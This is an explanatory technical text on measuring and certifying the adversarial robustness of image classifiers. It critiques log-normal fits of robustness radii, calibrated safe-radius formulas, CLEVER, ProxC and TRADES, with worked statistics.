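An image that is hard to attack on one network tends to be hard to attack on another, but not reliably. The rank correlation between two networks' critical ε values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where one pair's correlation was only 0.13. When two networks failed on the same image, they often mistook it for different digits.

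### Predicting robust accuracy from a log-normal fit

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Log-normal values are always positive, and the distribution has a long tail to the right, so a few images can be much more robust than the rest. It has two parameters, the median m and the spread s of the logarithms. The predicted share of correctly classified images that withstand every change up to ε is

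ρ(ε) = 1 − Φ( ln(ε/m) / s )

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. To get robust accuracy as usually reported, one multiplies this by the network's ordinary accuracy.

For relu_4_1024, m = 0.055 and s = 0.76 reproduce two of the measurements on training images, the mean critical ε of 0.073 and the 66% at 0.04. (A fit to all 93 distances would give slightly different parameters.) At a new budget of 0.1, ln(0.1/0.055)/0.76 is about 0.79, so the predicted share of images that withstand it is 1 − Φ(0.79), or about 21%. At 0.012, the fit predicts that about 2% of the images fail, but about 7% did. The sample is small, but this part of the curve matters most to someone who wants few failures.

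### What the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect

Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether a log-normal distribution fits the measured radii. The test finds the largest vertical distance D between the measured cumulative curve and the fitted one, then multiplies it by √n, where n is the number of images. At the usual 5% significance level, it rejects the fit if the result exceeds about 1.36. It rejected log-normality for one of the 12 networks, net_256x4. The two-sample version of the test found no significant difference between training and test images on any network.

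Bosman and colleagues conclude that one can reason about the critical ε of unseen images without measuring many of them. But failing to reject a distribution doesn't prove it correct. With 100 images, the test rejects only if D is above 0.136, so the fitted curve could be wrong by 13 percentage points at some budget and still pass. The five-point error for relu_4_1024 at 0.012 is well within this limit.

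The limit of 0.136 is also too high, because it applies to a distribution chosen before seeing the data. Fitting m and s to the same images brings the fitted curve closer to the measured one and makes D smaller. The Lilliefors version of the test corrects for this and rejects the fit when D exceeds about 0.089 with 100 images. Bosman and colleagues don't mention this correction, so some of the 11 networks that passed might have failed a corrected test. The 11 passes are also not independent, since all the networks were given nearly the same images.

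When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more training images on five of the networks, the new distances no longer passed as log-normal, although a two-sample test found no significant difference from the original ones. They blame the log-normality test, which they call overly conservative for large samples. That seems backwards, because a conservative test rejects too rarely. With 400 images the test's limit falls to 0.068, so it can detect smaller errors in the fit.

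Their point about the grid is stronger. Rounding every distance to a multiple of 0.002 turns a smooth curve into a step function, which can raise D by a few hundredths. This matters little when the limit is 0.136 but a lot when it is 0.068. The distances are probably close to log-normal, but not exactly log-normal.

The comparison between training and test images is also weak. With about 97 images in each sample, the two curves have to differ by almost 20 percentage points before the statistical test rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. The mean critical ε was lower on test images for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. Averaged over the networks, it was about 7% lower. Perhaps the networks are slightly more robust on images they were trained on, or perhaps these 100 test images happened to be harder. Because the same images appear in all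 12 comparisons, it isn't possible to tell which from these data.

### A rival claim of normal distributions

In an earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that the radii of correctly classified images often seemed to follow a different shape, a normal distribution. They wanted to reject suspicious images by checking how far each was from a change of prediction. On one MNIST network, rejecting every image with a certified radius below 0.01 removed 75% of ordinary misclassified images and at least 95% of adversarial examples, but only 3% of correctly classified images. They hoped to use the normal distribution to make this check harder to evade.

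They tested 100 images on each of 34 networks with D'Agostino and Pearson's test, which looks for asymmetry and unusually heavy or light tails. They report that 25 networks passed, but by the p-values in their table, only 22 pass at their stated cut-off of 0.05.

Bosman and colleagues say their log-normal result contradicts this claim, but the two studies measured different things. Nearly all of Liu and colleagues' radii came from a fast, incomplete verifier, so the shape of their distribution depends partly on how loose the verifier's proofs are. On one small network, the nonzero approximate radii ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact ones. On larger networks, the gap was unknown. Liu and colleagues also computed exact radii for the small network, and those failed the test for normality.

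A normal distribution would be a poor choice for some of the 12 networks. The least robust one, nn, had a mean critical ε of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022 on training images. A normal distribution with those values would give about 9% of images a negative distance, which is impossible. The most direct way to choose between the two distributions would be to fit both to the same exact distances and compare their predictions on new images, but neither study did this.

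### What changes after adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues next trained several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They trained them in three ways: standard training, adversarial training with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from a random start, and adversarial training with PGD. On MNIST, the training budgets were 0.2 for FGSM and 0.3 for PGD. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the budget was 8/255, or about 0.031, for both methods. For these two datasets, the researchers used α,β-CROWN, ordinary binary search and a coarser grid with steps of 1/255.

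The table gives the results for the fully connected networks. The means, gaps and unsolved cases are for test images. An image is unsolved if every query about it failed. Unsolved images have no lower or upper bound, so the means exclude them.

| Network | Training | Mean lower bound on critical ε | Average gap | Unsolved | Log-normal rejected, training images | Log-normal rejected, test images |
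|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | Standard | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0% | No | No |
| | FGSM | 0.174 | 0.003 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| | PGD | 0.268 | 0.003 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Standard | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0% | No | No |
| | FGSM | 0.223 | 0.003 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| | PGD | 0.290 | 0.003 | 0% | No | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 units per layer | Standard | 0.002 | 0.008 | 30% | No | Yes |
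| | FGSM | 0.036 | 0.017 | 51% | No | No |
| | PGD | 0.006 | 0.023 | 62% | Yes | Yes |
| GTSRB, 256 units per layer | Standard | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| | FGSM | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0% | No | No |
| | PGD | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0% | No | No |
| GTSRB, 1,024 units per layer | Standard | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| | FGSM | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0% | No | Yes |
| | PGD | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0% | Yes | No |

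(The two standard MNIST means come from the main experiment. The paper's later comparison lists 0.031 and 0.073 instead, which seem to be values for training images.)

PGD training clearly improved robustness on MNIST. The mean lower bound rose about tenfold on nn and about fourfold on relu_4_1024, and the gaps between the lower and upper bounds are tiny compared with these increases. However, PGD training also reduced test accuracy on relu_4_1024 from about 94% to 78%. Adversarial training clearly made the smaller GTSRB network more robust too, since its lower bounds after training are well above the standard network's mean upper bound of 0.013.

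The improvement is less certain for the larger GTSRB network. Its mean critical ε lies between 0.007 and 0.017 after standard training and between 0.015 and 0.044 after PGD training. These ranges overlap slightly, so the bounds alone don't prove an improvement. But the PGD-trained network has the higher lower bound and also did better under attack. Under PGD at 8/255, it classified 38.5% of test images correctly, compared with 15.5% for the standard network.

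Adversarial training also made verification harder. On nn, verification timed out 3 times after standard training, 209 times after FGSM training, and 178 times after PGD training.

A plausible reason the log-normal fit fails on the adversarially trained MNIST networks is that a log-normal distribution has a long right tail and no upper limit, while these networks' distances can't spread far above 0.3. Training against changes of up to 0.3 probably moves many distances close to that value, and Risse and colleagues had already seen curves change slope near the training budget. A change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which the network can assign to only one class, so every correctly classified image of another class can be misclassified with a change of 0.5 or less.

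The pattern is reversed for the smaller GTSRB network, where the test rejects log-normality after standard training but not after either kind of adversarial training. The coarse grid may explain much of this. The standard network's mean radius of 0.008 is only two grid steps, so many of its images must share the same few values. If about 30% of the 84 images share a single value, the test will reject any smooth distribution. After adversarial training the mean is six or seven grid steps, and the jumps in the empirical distribution are much smaller.

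### Convolutional networks and the abstract's general claim

The measurements were worse on convolutional networks. For two MNIST architectures, failed queries widened the gap for 73% to 100% of test images, depending on the training. Only one version improved by a large amount, from a mean lower bound of 0.127 after standard training to 0.288 after PGD training at a budget of 0.3. Bosman and colleagues excluded the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB from their further analysis because too many images were unsolved or had a lower bound of zero.

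In their abstract, Bosman and colleagues write that most distributions from adversarially trained networks do not follow a log-normal distribution. Their tables cover 20 such networks, including one trained with DiffAI, which uses bounds on the network's outputs instead of an attack. For three of the 20, some lower bounds were zero, which rules out a log-normal fit from the start. These are the results for the other 17:

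| Images | Log-normal rejected | Log-normal not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 9 | 8 |
| Training | 7 | 10 |

So "most" is true of the test images by a margin of one network, but not of the training images. It describes MNIST much better, where the statistical test rejected log-normality on the test images of seven of the eight adversarially trained networks, including all four fully connected ones, which have the tightest measurements.

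Elsewhere, seven of nine passed on test images, but these passes are weak evidence. The verifier solved only 17 test images on some CIFAR-10 networks, and with so few, the fitted curve can be off by about 30 percentage points and still pass. On the larger GTSRB network with PGD training, the average gap is almost twice the mean lower bound, so the test measured the verifier's results more than the network's true distances.

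Adversarial training does not explain every failure of the log-normal fit. Besides the original 12 MNIST networks, the tables include six networks with standard training for which Bosman and colleagues could run the test. It rejected log-normality on the test images of five of them. The log-normal pattern seems specific to fully connected networks with standard training on MNIST.

### When the missing images may be different

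On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier failed to solve 17 of 57 correctly classified test images after standard training, 18 of 35 after FGSM training and 29 of 47 after PGD training. If the unsolved images are as robust as the rest, leaving them out only makes the estimate less precise. But if a verifier fails more often at some adversarial distances than at others, the measured distribution is biased, and adding more images does not correct it.

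The direction of the bias is unclear. A verifier can quickly find an adversarial example for a very fragile image, so the unsolved images would be more robust than average. However, most failures on this network were errors, such as running out of memory, rather than time-outs (7,829 errors and 219 time-outs after PGD training). Memory use may depend more on how many of the network's units are uncertain than on how far the image is from the decision boundary.

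The attack results suggest the problem is serious. The PGD-trained network classified 51.0% of test images correctly, and 26.4% under PGD at 8/255 (about 0.031). About half of the images it got right withstood the attack, yet the mean lower bound for the solved images was only 0.006. Loose proofs, unrepresentative images or undetected adversarial examples could each explain part of the difference. Without assumptions about the 29 unsolved images, the share of the 47 images that are robust at a given budget is uncertain by at least 62 percentage points.

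Bosman and colleagues declined to replace unsolved images with ones easier to verify, because this would favour easy images. But a distribution fitted only to the solved images also favours easy ones. The researchers acknowledged that the network's measurements were poor and excluded it from further analysis.

### Estimating the distribution from fewer images

If distances were close enough to log-normal, measuring fewer images could save a lot of computation. In the master's thesis *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Kielhöfer (2024) tested this on three of the 12 MNIST networks, using about 1,000 test images for each. Kielhöfer wanted to estimate the fifth percentile of the critical ε, which is the budget at which 5% of correctly classified images fail.

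Kielhöfer's method uses both bounds for each image. An image with lower bound l and upper bound u contributes a factor of F(u) − F(l) to the likelihood, which is the probability that the fitted distribution gives to the interval between them. A time-out makes the interval wider. Using the interval is better than treating the lower bound as the exact distance, but it doesn't solve the problem of unsolved images, because an image that could have any distance contributes a factor of about 1, which is the same as leaving it out.

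Kielhöfer ran the method 100 times on each of three networks, using different sets of about 30 images. The 95% intervals overlapped a reference interval, calculated from all the images without assuming a distribution, in 95, 81 and 86 of the runs. Overlap is a lenient standard, since two intervals can overlap even if one is mostly wrong. On average, 22% to 48% of each estimated interval lay inside the reference interval. Kielhöfer concluded that the distances are only approximately log-normal, and that the assumption needs relaxing before anyone can rely on it. For relu_4_1024, the reference interval for the fifth percentile was 0.007 to 0.015. The log-normal in the worked example, based on training images, gives a fifth percentile of about 0.016.

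In a later paper, *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues were more optimistic about the same three networks. They proposed this percentile as a summary of robustness and compared two ways of computing a confidence interval for it. One method assumes that the distances are log-normal, and the other only sorts them. With 100 images, the sorting method's 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest, whatever the distribution.

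The log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. Kielhöfer and colleagues judged the log-normal method accurate because the range covered by its intervals over 1,000 repetitions always overlapped the reference value. This is again a lenient check, because overlap doesn't show that 95% of the intervals contain the true percentile. As the sample grows, the interval shrinks around whatever value the log-normal assumption gives, so a small error in the assumption eventually matters more than chance variation. Measuring twice as many images to avoid this problem seems reasonable, at least on networks as small as these.

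Both methods assume that new images come from the same source as the measured ones. A change in the mix of classes alone can break this assumption. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that, for MNIST classifiers, the distribution of radii differed significantly between digits in most cases. A curve fitted to an even mix of digits could therefore be wrong for a postal system that reads mostly ones and sevens.

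## How is a fitted safe radius tested for violations?

A log-normal curve fitted to measured distances predicts only how many images will withstand a change of a given size, whereas a fitted safe radius predicts, for each image, a distance within which the network's prediction should not change. A formula calculates this radius from a quantity that is quick to compute, such as the gap between the network's scores for its top two classes. The formula's constants are fitted to a sample of images instead of derived from a proof, so some radii will be too long. To test the formula, researchers search for errors within the predicted radii of new images and compare the share of images where they find one with the share that the formula allows.

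### A radius proportional to the margin

The simplest such formula multiplies the logit margin M, the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up, by a constant:

safe radius = c × M

For a two-class linear classifier, the right c makes the radius exact, because the distance to the boundary is the score divided by a norm of the weights. For a network whose Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at most L, setting c = 1/(√2·L) gives a certificate, but the provable L for an ordinary network is usually so large that the radii are close to zero. Fitting c to data gives larger radii, but some of them fail.

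We fit c on correctly classified images that the network did not train on. For each image, we find the distance r to its nearest misclassified point and calculate the ratio r/M. The formula fails on an image when c is at least as large as this ratio. If we have 199 calibration images and set c just below the tenth-smallest ratio, the formula fails on nine of them. When a new image from the same source is ranked with these by ratio, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. The formula fails if it takes one of the first ten, so the chance of failure is 10 in 200, or 5%.

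In practice r is unknown. If we use attack distances instead, the ratios are too large, so c is too large and the true failure rate is 5% or more. If we use certified radii, c is too small, so the failure rate is at most 5%, but the predicted radii may be too short to be useful.

In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) measure "adversarial hardness", the largest perturbation size at which random changes almost never cause an error. Like the margin, it takes little compute to measure. They found that it correlates strongly with the distances that white-box attacks find, although measuring it doesn't require the network's weights. They warn that it is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a radius based on it would need the same testing as one based on the margin.

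### Violated, confirmed or undecided

An attack and a certificate together sort the held-out images into three groups. An image is violated if the attack finds a misclassified point inside the predicted radius, and confirmed if the certificate covers the whole radius. Otherwise it is undecided. Here are three invented images with c = 0.05:

| Image | Margin | Predicted radius | Certified radius | Attack distance | Result |
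|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Confirmed |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Violated |
| 3 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.55 | Undecided |

The true distance for image 3 lies somewhere between 0.12 and 0.55, so the predicted radius of 0.30 could be right or wrong.

Suppose 1,000 held-out images divide into 80 violated, 620 confirmed and 300 undecided. Someone who ran only the attack would report a failure rate of 8%. The true rate among these images could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, because every undecided image might have an adversarial example that the attack missed. An image that is both violated and confirmed suggests a software error, or bad luck if the certificate is probabilistic.

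Random changes are a much weaker way to find violations than attacks. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) tested 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of them had violations. Ten billion random samples per property missed the violations for eight of these, while the paper's own method found violations of all 172. That method keeps the tenth of the samples closest to a violation, copies them, moves the copies at random, and repeats.

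Any violation the method finds proves that the radius is unsafe, but finding none shows only that violations are probably very rare among random changes. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit a violation too rare for their method to find. On 50 images of handwritten digits, they used the share with no detectable violations as an upper limit on the share that were robust, and the share certified by Wong and Kolter's method as a lower limit.

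### How much a count of violations proves

If an attack finds 80 violations in 1,000 images, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is 6.4% to 9.9%. Under the binomial distribution, a true rate of 6.4% gives a 2.5% chance of 80 or more violations, and a true rate of 9.9% gives a 2.5% chance of 80 or fewer. The whole interval is above 5%, so this value of c fails too often.

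If an attack finds no violations in 300 images, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is the rate p at which 300 images in a row would pass 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1.2%

(Someone who cares only about the upper limit can allow a 5% chance of error there, which gives 1.0%. The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of images.)

Both intervals cover only the violations that this attack can find. An interval for all violations takes its lower limit from the violated images and its upper limit from the violated and undecided images together. With 80 violated and 300 undecided out of 1,000, the interval is 6.4% to about 41%. If the attack finds no violations in 300 images but 60 are undecided, the upper limit is about 25% instead of 1.2%. Testing more images barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the undecided images, where the attack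 finds no violation and the certificate can't rule one out.

The true failure rate also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration sample. When 199 images determine c, the rate averages 5% across samples, but for any one sample it can easily be as low as 2.4% or as high as 8.4%. The 80 violations therefore show that this particular c is too large, but not that the fitting procedure is wrong. With 1,999 calibration images and c just below the hundredth-smallest ratio, the range narrows to between 4.1% and 6.0%.

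The size of each violation is also worth reporting, because a predicted radius of 0.40 is only slightly wrong if the attack distance is 0.39 but badly wrong if it is 0.04.

### Reused images and other models

The value of c can't be tested on the images used to choose it. In the example above, the formula fails on exactly nine of the 199 calibration images, regardless of the network.

A less obvious mistake is to try several formulas on the test images and report only the best result. Suppose a researcher tests 20 formulas on 300 images, and each formula has a true failure rate of 5%. Each formula fails on 15 images on average, but if their results are independent, the best will typically fail on about eight, or 2.7%. Failures are usually somewhat correlated across formulas tested on the same images, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The researcher can avoid this problem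 by choosing the formula and c on one set of images, then testing that choice once on another set.

A constant c fitted to one model can also fail on another. Under ℓ∞, the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has a distance-to-score ratio of 1/7 for every image, so a c just below 1/7 never fails. For a classifier with weights (1, 0), the ratio is 1, so the same c is safe but gives radii about a seventh of the true distance. Multiplying this second classifier's scores by ten leaves its predictions and distances unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1/10. The same c then gives radii about 43% too long for every image.

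Adversarial training can change both the scale of a network's logits and the distances to its decision boundaries. A c fitted to a standard network may therefore be too small or too large for an adversarially trained one, and a low violation rate on the standard network is no evidence of a low rate on the other. Even refitting c may not be enough, because the formula makes the radius proportional to the margin, while the distances on the MNIST networks trained with PGD probably cluster near the training budget of 0.3. On such a network, violations would tend to occur on the images with the largest margins, where the formula gives the largest radii.

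New data can cause the same problem. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) fitted bounds on how far a medical image classifier's stated confidence can drift from its actual accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1. They grouped predictions by confidence and measured coverage, the share of groups that stayed within their bound. For one network, ResNet-18, coverage was 95% to 99% on ordinary test data but only 23% to 57% on three sets of organ scans whose test images differed from the training images.

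Fillioux and colleagues call the bounds certified, but the bounds depend on the size of the gradient at a single point, which they describe as an approximation to the local Lipschitz constant. The tests also used standard attacks designed to change labels. Attacks designed to distort confidence might have violated more of the bounds.

### CLEVER and the largest gradient

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is an influential early attempt to estimate a safe radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a score that did not depend on any particular attack and that they could compute for large ImageNet networks. CLEVER estimates a separate constant for each image and each wrong class, instead of one c for all images.

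Let z_y be the logit of the predicted class and z_j the logit of another class j. Let L_j be the largest gradient of z_y − z_j anywhere within distance R of the image. (For ℓ2 attacks, the size of the gradient is its ℓ2 norm, and for ℓ∞ attacks, its ℓ1 norm.) Moving the image by a distance t closes the gap by at most L_j·t, so the prediction cannot change within

min( R, min over j of (z_y − z_j) / L_j )

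If L_j were known, this would be a certificate. Finding the largest gradient is about as hard as verifying the network, however, so CLEVER estimates it from random points near the image. It draws the points in batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᵏ ) for y below a

Under extreme-value theory, the maxima of large batches tend towards this shape if the underlying quantity has a finite upper limit and its distribution tapers off smoothly there. The parameter a is that limit, and CLEVER uses its fitted value as the estimate of L_j. Suppose the gap between two logits is 2, the batch maxima lie mostly between 7 and 7.8, and the fitted limit is 8. The score for class j is then 2/8 = 0.25.

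The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient is large only in a small region. If its norm reaches 20 in one-billionth of the volume around the image, the correct formula guarantees a radius of only 0.1. But 200,000 random points would almost certainly miss that region, so the fitted curve would not reflect it. An attack has a better chance of finding the region because it follows gradients towards places where the margin shrinks.

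Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The counterexample is an ordinary, fragile network that first rounds every input value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the images, so the network remains fragile. But it makes the output a staircase function of the input, which is flat almost everywhere, so all the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER treats the network as if its output never changed.

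The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow showed that this exclusion doesn't solve the problem. Replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp satisfies the theory's conditions, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. This is gradient masking, the same problem that causes attacks to overestimate robustness. Numerical rounding can produce similar effects by accident, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its gradient becomes zero. CLEVER doesn't detect when this happens, so a high score could result from either a robust network or a failed measurement.

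Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image. It uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer that turns them into probabilities, and its random points are likely to fall outside small regions where the gradient is masked. For a known rounding step, they suggested keeping the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when computing gradients. Attackers already used this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation.

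They tried it on an ImageNet network with 121 layers, using 200 batches of 1,024 points. One version of the network reduced each colour value from eight bits to three, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. These are the average ℓ2 scores, next to the average distances that a strong attack found on the same images:

| Wrong class | Score, original network | Score, 3-bit colour | Score, JPEG | Attack distance |
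|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The reply stops rounding from inflating the score, so it deals with masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that users may be able to work around known problems. The objection about silent failures still stands, because using logits doesn't help with saturated units deeper in the network. The corrected score is also not a lower bound. With three-bit colour, an arbitrarily small change can make a value just below a rounding threshold jump by about an eighth of its range, and the substitute gradient ignores this jump.

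The table is also not a test for violations, because it compares averages. The average score can be well below the average attack distance even if the score exceeds the attack distance on a fifth of the images. Comparing the two values for each image would have been more informative and needed no new measurements. Webb and colleagues state that CLEVER's estimates are often larger than known attack distances, citing Goodfellow. But Goodfellow's paper contains a constructed counterexample and no measurements, so it shows that such violations are possible and doesn't show how often they occur.

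There is some indirect evidence that CLEVER scores can be too high. Weng and colleagues had presented the higher scores of networks trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to protect them, as a success. In their reply to Goodfellow, they list the same method among the gradient-masking techniques that attackers can bypass. The higher scores might still be accurate, since such a defence may increase the true distances a little.

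### A calibrated substitute for randomized smoothing

A newer approach allows some wrong predictions but controls how often they occur. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied it to randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over many noisy copies of an image. They replace the full certificate with a proxy certificate, ProxC, which uses 50 noisy copies to choose the class and then runs the network on one more. The full certificate would need another 1,950 copies instead of that one. If the network gives the chosen class a probability above a threshold λ on the extra copy, ProxC approves the image at a fixed radius. Otherwise it abstains.

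The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method for keeping an average error rate below a chosen tolerance α without assuming any particular distribution for the data. It requires a few hundred images from the same source as future images, but not their labels. On each calibration image, the researchers run both the full certificate and the one-copy check. If the certificate refuses an image and the check approves it, they count a possible false approval. They then choose the lowest λ that satisfies

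(1 + number of possible false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ α_r

where n is the number of calibration images. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the unseen image being a failure.

The limit α_r is stricter than α because the calibration images are unmodified, while future images may not be. An attacker who moves an image by r can make the check more likely to approve it, but the smoothing bound restricts how much more likely. Running that bound backwards gives

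α_r = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

For a tolerance of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and noise of σ = 0.5, α_r is about 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the method therefore allows at most 12 possible false approvals.

ProxC guarantees that, at most 5% of the time, it will approve an image whose prediction an attacker has changed. This rate is an average over future images, calibration samples and random noise, so a particular approved image may have an adversarial example well inside the radius without violating the guarantee.

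These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14:

| Method | Images certified | Passes through the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing for the images it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

(The 829 passes imply that ProxC rejected 39.9% of the images, but the 56.11% implies that it rejected 43.9%, so the two figures probably come from different runs.)

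ProxC certifies far fewer images at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 29.0% of the images, while smoothing certified 54.7%. At 0.75, ProxC certified none.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report an error of 2.29% at a radius of 0.14. This appears to be the share of unmodified images that ProxC approved and the full certificate refused. The combined method in the last row certifies everything that either method approves, and its 72.35% is exactly the full certificate's 70.06% plus 2.29%. The error should therefore be compared with the 2.7% limit for unmodified images rather than the 5% tolerance. Inverting the smoothing bound shows that an error of 2.29% on unmodified images could rise to at most about 4.3% under attack.

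The full certificate confirms about 96% of ProxC's approvals and leaves the other 4% undecided. None count as violated, because the 2.29% error doesn't come from an attack. Some of the undecided images are probably robust, since smoothing often rejects images only because it can't prove them safe. The error is therefore more likely to overcount false approvals than to undercount them, unlike an attack's count of violations, which is more likely to be too low.

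Zargarbashi and colleagues tested attacked images on CIFAR-10, using a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. At a radius of 0.12, they reported an error of 0.69%, compared with 2.2% on unmodified images. An attack can't make a sound certificate safer, so the two error rates must be calculated differently. The 0.69% probably includes only predictions that the attack changed.

Results also differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, about 12% of the cat and deer images that ProxC approved had failed full certification, compared with only 4% of the ship images. Most of the doubtful approvals had scores just above the threshold. The error was 10% to 11% for images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, but 0.1% for those in the top tenth of scores. A user who needs reliability for each class could calibrate a separate threshold for each,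 but this requires many more images.

The error varies more from one calibration to the next when the calibration set is small. Over 500 random choices of 50 CIFAR-10 images, the error at a radius of 0.12 averaged 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With 500 images, it averaged 2.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the error from a single calibration could still easily exceed the 3.0% limit. At a radius of 0.5, the method approves nothing unless it has at least 244 calibration images.

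### Ceilings on any classifier's robustness

A fitted bound can also predict an upper limit on how robust a classifier could be. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives such a limit from a model of the images. It assumes that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that g is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most ω(t).

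A classifier divides the space of possible z into regions, one for each class. A theorem about normal distributions says that these regions can't all keep most of their points far from the boundary. For K classes, the share of images within a distance η of a different prediction is at least

sum over i of [ Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i) ]

where Φ(a_i) is the share of images that the classifier does not assign to class i. With two equally common classes, at least 68% of the points z lie within a distance of 1 from the other class. With d = 100, a typical z has a length of about 10, so this is a change of about a tenth. With ten equally common classes, 25% of the points lie within about 0.16. The ceiling applies to any classifier that predicts classes in these proportions. (One that gives every image the same label escapes it, because it has no boundary.)

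Fawzi and colleagues quantified this for CIFAR-10 by training a generator on the data set and estimating how fast the generator's images can change. The table shows the distance within which the prediction changes for 25% of images, as a percentage of the typical length of an image. The third column allows only changes that lead to another image the generator can produce, and the last column allows any change.

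| CIFAR-10 classifier | Error on unmodified images | Changes within the generator's range | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | – | 10% | 10% |
| VGG, standard training | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For unrestricted changes, the adversarially trained network's distance is ten times that of the standard network with the same kind of architecture, but only a fiftieth of the ceiling. These distances were measured with an attack, so the true ones could be smaller. The ceiling therefore leaves room for much better classifiers, though it doesn't show that anyone can build them.

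Only certificates can show a violation of the ceiling, because an attack that finds a closer adversarial example is consistent with it. At the 10% level, the ceiling implies that for at least 25% of images, the prediction changes within a tenth of the image's length. A classifier would violate this if more than 75% of images had larger certified radii. If certificates covered this distance for 800 out of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the true share would start at about 77%, and the estimated ceiling would be wrong. No current certificate comes close. For a CIFAR-10 image, a tenth of the length is an ℓ2 distance of at least 1, and LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% of images at 0.42.

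Such a violation would mean that one of the theorem's inputs was wrong, not the theorem itself, which follows from its assumptions. One of two obvious candidates is the generator's smoothness, which Fawzi and colleagues estimated from only 100 random points, using gradient ascent to look for the largest change around each one. If the search missed larger changes, the estimated ceiling is too low. CLEVER has the same weakness, since underestimating the maximum also makes its bound wrong.

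A poor generator could also explain an apparent violation. The 10% figure applies to images that the generator produces, not to real photographs. For real images, the paper proves a separate ceiling on the average distance, which adds a term δ for how far the generated distribution is from the true one. The experiments don't estimate δ. If a certified classifier exceeded the 10% ceiling on real photographs, that might therefore show only that the generator modeled them poorly. A test that rules out this explanation would have to use generated images.

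## How does TRADES train a classifier, and can its measured gains be trusted?

TRADES, one of the best-known forms of adversarial training, lets the trainer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. On CIFAR-10, it beat Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training (PGD training) by more than nine percentage points, but the lead is usually two points or less when both methods use the same training recipe. Some TRADES networks also look robust only because the PGD attack fails to find their adversarial examples.

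### Two ways to fail under attack

A classifier can fail on an image in two ways. Either it mislabels the unmodified image, or it labels that image correctly but makes an error somewhere within the perturbation budget ε. No image can belong to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a change of at most ε can make it get wrong. For the five invented images with distances of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, a budget of 8 gives a natural error of 20%, a boundary error of 60% and a robust error of 80%.

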